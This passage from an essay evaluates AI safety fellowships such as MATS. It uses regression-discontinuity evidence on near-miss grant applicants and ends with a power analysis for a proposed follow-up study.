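| Summer 2023 or winter 2023–24 | 20 | 85% |
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% |

The last group answered during their programme or soon after it. The numbers are small, and successful alumni were probably more likely to respond, but a programme with many recent fellows is likely to have a lower publication rate even if those fellows are as good as earlier ones.

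Anthropic may also have changed what it counts, since "public technical outputs" could include code or a dataset that wouldn't count as published work. Besides safety research, the programme now covers security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Security researchers sometimes have to keep a finding private until someone fixes the flaw, and economics papers can take years to appear.

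Anthropic could settle much of this by reporting, for each cohort and track, the share of fellows who had published within six months of finishing. If that share has fallen within the same track, lack of time isn't the explanation. The fall still wouldn't mean that growth was a mistake. In the example above, the 150 newer fellows had published more than twice as much in total as the 50 earlier ones, though that doesn't show whether the extra work was useful.

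### The people turned away

No AI safety fellowship appears to have published a follow-up of the applicants it rejected or waitlisted. *MATS fellow selection* draws on five rounds of applications, but its later evidence, which comes from mentors' ratings, reviews of research plans, publications and the alumni survey, covers only people who got in.

*Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* covers only the rejected applicants who applied again. The rest may have found safety jobs without a fellowship, joined teams that make AI more capable, or stayed in their old careers. It would be useful for the field to know how many did each.

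A fair test of what a fellowship adds needs to compare applicants who barely got in with those who narrowly missed. Comparing all fellows with all rejected applicants wouldn't show this, because the fellows were probably stronger to begin with.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Economists call this kind of comparison regression discontinuity. Suppose a funder marks applications out of 100 and funds every one that scores 80 or more. Applicants who score 95 are probably better than those who score 60, but the difference between 80 and 79 may depend on which reviewer read the application. If people at 80 later do much better than people at 79, while people at 79 do about as well as people at 78, the grant probably made the difference.

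Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff shows a fellowship's effect only if applicants can't control which side they land on. It also measures the effect only for people near the cutoff, who may benefit more or less than the strongest applicants would.

In practice, some people above the cutoff turn the money down and some below it get funded anyway. A "fuzzy" regression discontinuity allows for this:

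Effect of funding = (difference in average outcome across the cutoff) / (difference in share funded across the cutoff)

If the funder pays 90% of people just above the cutoff and 10% of those just below, and the share who become professors is 8 percentage points higher in the first group, the estimated effect of funding is 8 / 0.8 = 10 percentage points.

### What near misses in science did next

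*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) examines this effect, the tendency for early success to bring more success, in a Dutch programme that had awarded €2.4 billion to 3,660 researchers since 2000. Among recent PhDs who applied for a €250,000 early-career grant, the paper compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked applicants who missed out.

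| Later outcome | Just missed | Just won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won received more than twice as much in later grants as those who narrowly missed, a difference of about €180,000. Applicants at neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list differed little, which suggests the gap came from winning rather than ability.

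Part of the gap arose because more of the near misses stopped applying. Among those who did apply for a mid-career grant, 25% of near misses and 44% of winners succeeded. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. Near misses hadn't left academia or moved abroad more often than winners. Winners didn't gain an advantage in publications or citations, so the early grant doesn't seem to have made them measurably more productive.

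Other studies of early-career awards also find effects on later funding. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* covers people who applied for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1996 and 2008. It estimates that a fellowship raised the chance of a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of an R01, the grant that usually marks an independent research career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* finds that a grant increased research income but made no other difference to academic output overall. Women who won grants did gain citations and influence compared with women who didn't.

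Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found a more surprising pattern among junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for R01 grants, which average $1.3 million over five years. The sample had 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses. The two groups were alike beforehand on all 11 measures the researchers checked, including citations, experience and institution.

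In a fuzzy regression discontinuity analysis, narrowly missing an NIH grant led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years. But the near-miss applicants who stayed published as many papers as the winners, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

Wang and colleagues think that the setback itself made people better. The simplest alternative explanation is that rejection drove out weaker scientists, which raised the average of those who remained. To test this, the team removed the winners with the poorest records of highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people, and the near misses still did better.

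That correction may be too small, though. Suppose the near misses and the winners each start as a group of 100 people, with the same mix of ability. The weakest 30 near misses leave, while 20 winners leave for reasons unrelated to ability. Removing the weakest ten of the remaining winners leaves 70 people in each group, but the near misses are the best 70 of the original 100, while the winners are the best 70 of a random 80. The near misses would look better even though rejection had improved nobody. Wang and colleagues found no difference in earlier record between the people who stayed in each group, which counts against this explanation, but past papers may be a poor measure of determination.

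### What carries over to AI safety

These studies measure an award's effect on the person who gets it, which can differ greatly from its effect on the field. The Dutch winners' extra €180,000 came from competitions with limited budgets, so other researchers would probably have received much of it otherwise. Universities would presumably have filled most of the professorships anyway. A fellowship could likewise greatly help its fellows' careers while leaving the field about the same size.

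An R01 pays for years of research by a scientist established enough to lead a project, while a fellowship gives a newcomer a few months of supervision and some contacts. A fellowship could have a larger effect than a grant because it can be someone's way into the field, or a smaller one because it's short and several other programmes offer something similar.

The evidence on discouragement seems the most likely to apply to AI safety fellowships. People rejected by one can often return to a well-paid career elsewhere, so applicants who narrowly miss out may give up even more readily than Dutch academics. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, and the spring 2026 review of hiring proposes something similar for fellowships.

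### A follow-up study for one fellowship

MATS is well placed to run a similar study because it knows which applicants mentors ranked but couldn't take. There were 63 such applicants in summer 2026.

MATS has no single cutoff because each stream ranks its own applicants. The study should compare people near the cutoff on the same stream's list, or at least within the same track. Otherwise, differences between tracks might look like effects of the fellowship, since ranked theory applicants were much more likely than others to be turned away.

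Two years later, someone who doesn't know who got a place could look up the jobs of people in both groups and use one written definition to judge which count as AI safety work. Public profiles would help, because a survey with the 2024 response rate of 46% would get answers from only about 29 of the 63. Experts could also read each person's best piece of work and rate its usefulness without knowing who had been a fellow.

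The main difficulty is sample size. Suppose 75% of fellows are working in the field after two years. The table shows how many people the study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes two groups of equal size and no missing data.

| Near misses working in the field | Difference | People needed in each group | Rounds with 63 near misses each |
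|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10 points | About 330 | 6 |
| 60% | 15 points | About 150 | 3 |
| 55% | 20 points | About 90 | 2 |
| 50% | 25 points | About 60 | 1 |

A study of one round could therefore detect only a very large effect. If it compared all 126 people who got offers with the 63 who didn't and found a gap of 15 points, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 29.

The study would actually need more people because many wouldn't stay in their assigned group. In summer 2026, about one offer in seven went unused. If a third of the near misses soon joined MATS or a similar programme, the share of people who did a fellowship would differ between the groups by about 52 percentage points, and a true effect of 15 points would appear as only about 8. Detecting that would take roughly 540 people in each group, or nine rounds. With three rounds a year, MATS would need three years to collect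 applicants and two more to get the last results. Wang and colleagues had nearly 1,200 people close to the cutoff, but they drew on 16 years of applications to one of the world's largest research funders.

Several fellowships could reach the required sample size faster by pooling their records, if applicants consented and the programmes agreed on what counts as a near miss. A programme could also fill its last few places by lottery when mentors consider the remaining candidates equally good. This would make the candidates admitted by lottery comparable by design to those turned away, though it wouldn't reduce the sample size needed.

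Even a large study of this kind would measure only how fellowships affect fellows. To estimate the gain to the field, researchers would also have to ask each employer who hired a fellow or a near miss whether they would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, hired someone much worse, or left the job empty. If most would have hired someone nearly as good, even a 15-point effect on fellows' careers would add few people to the field.
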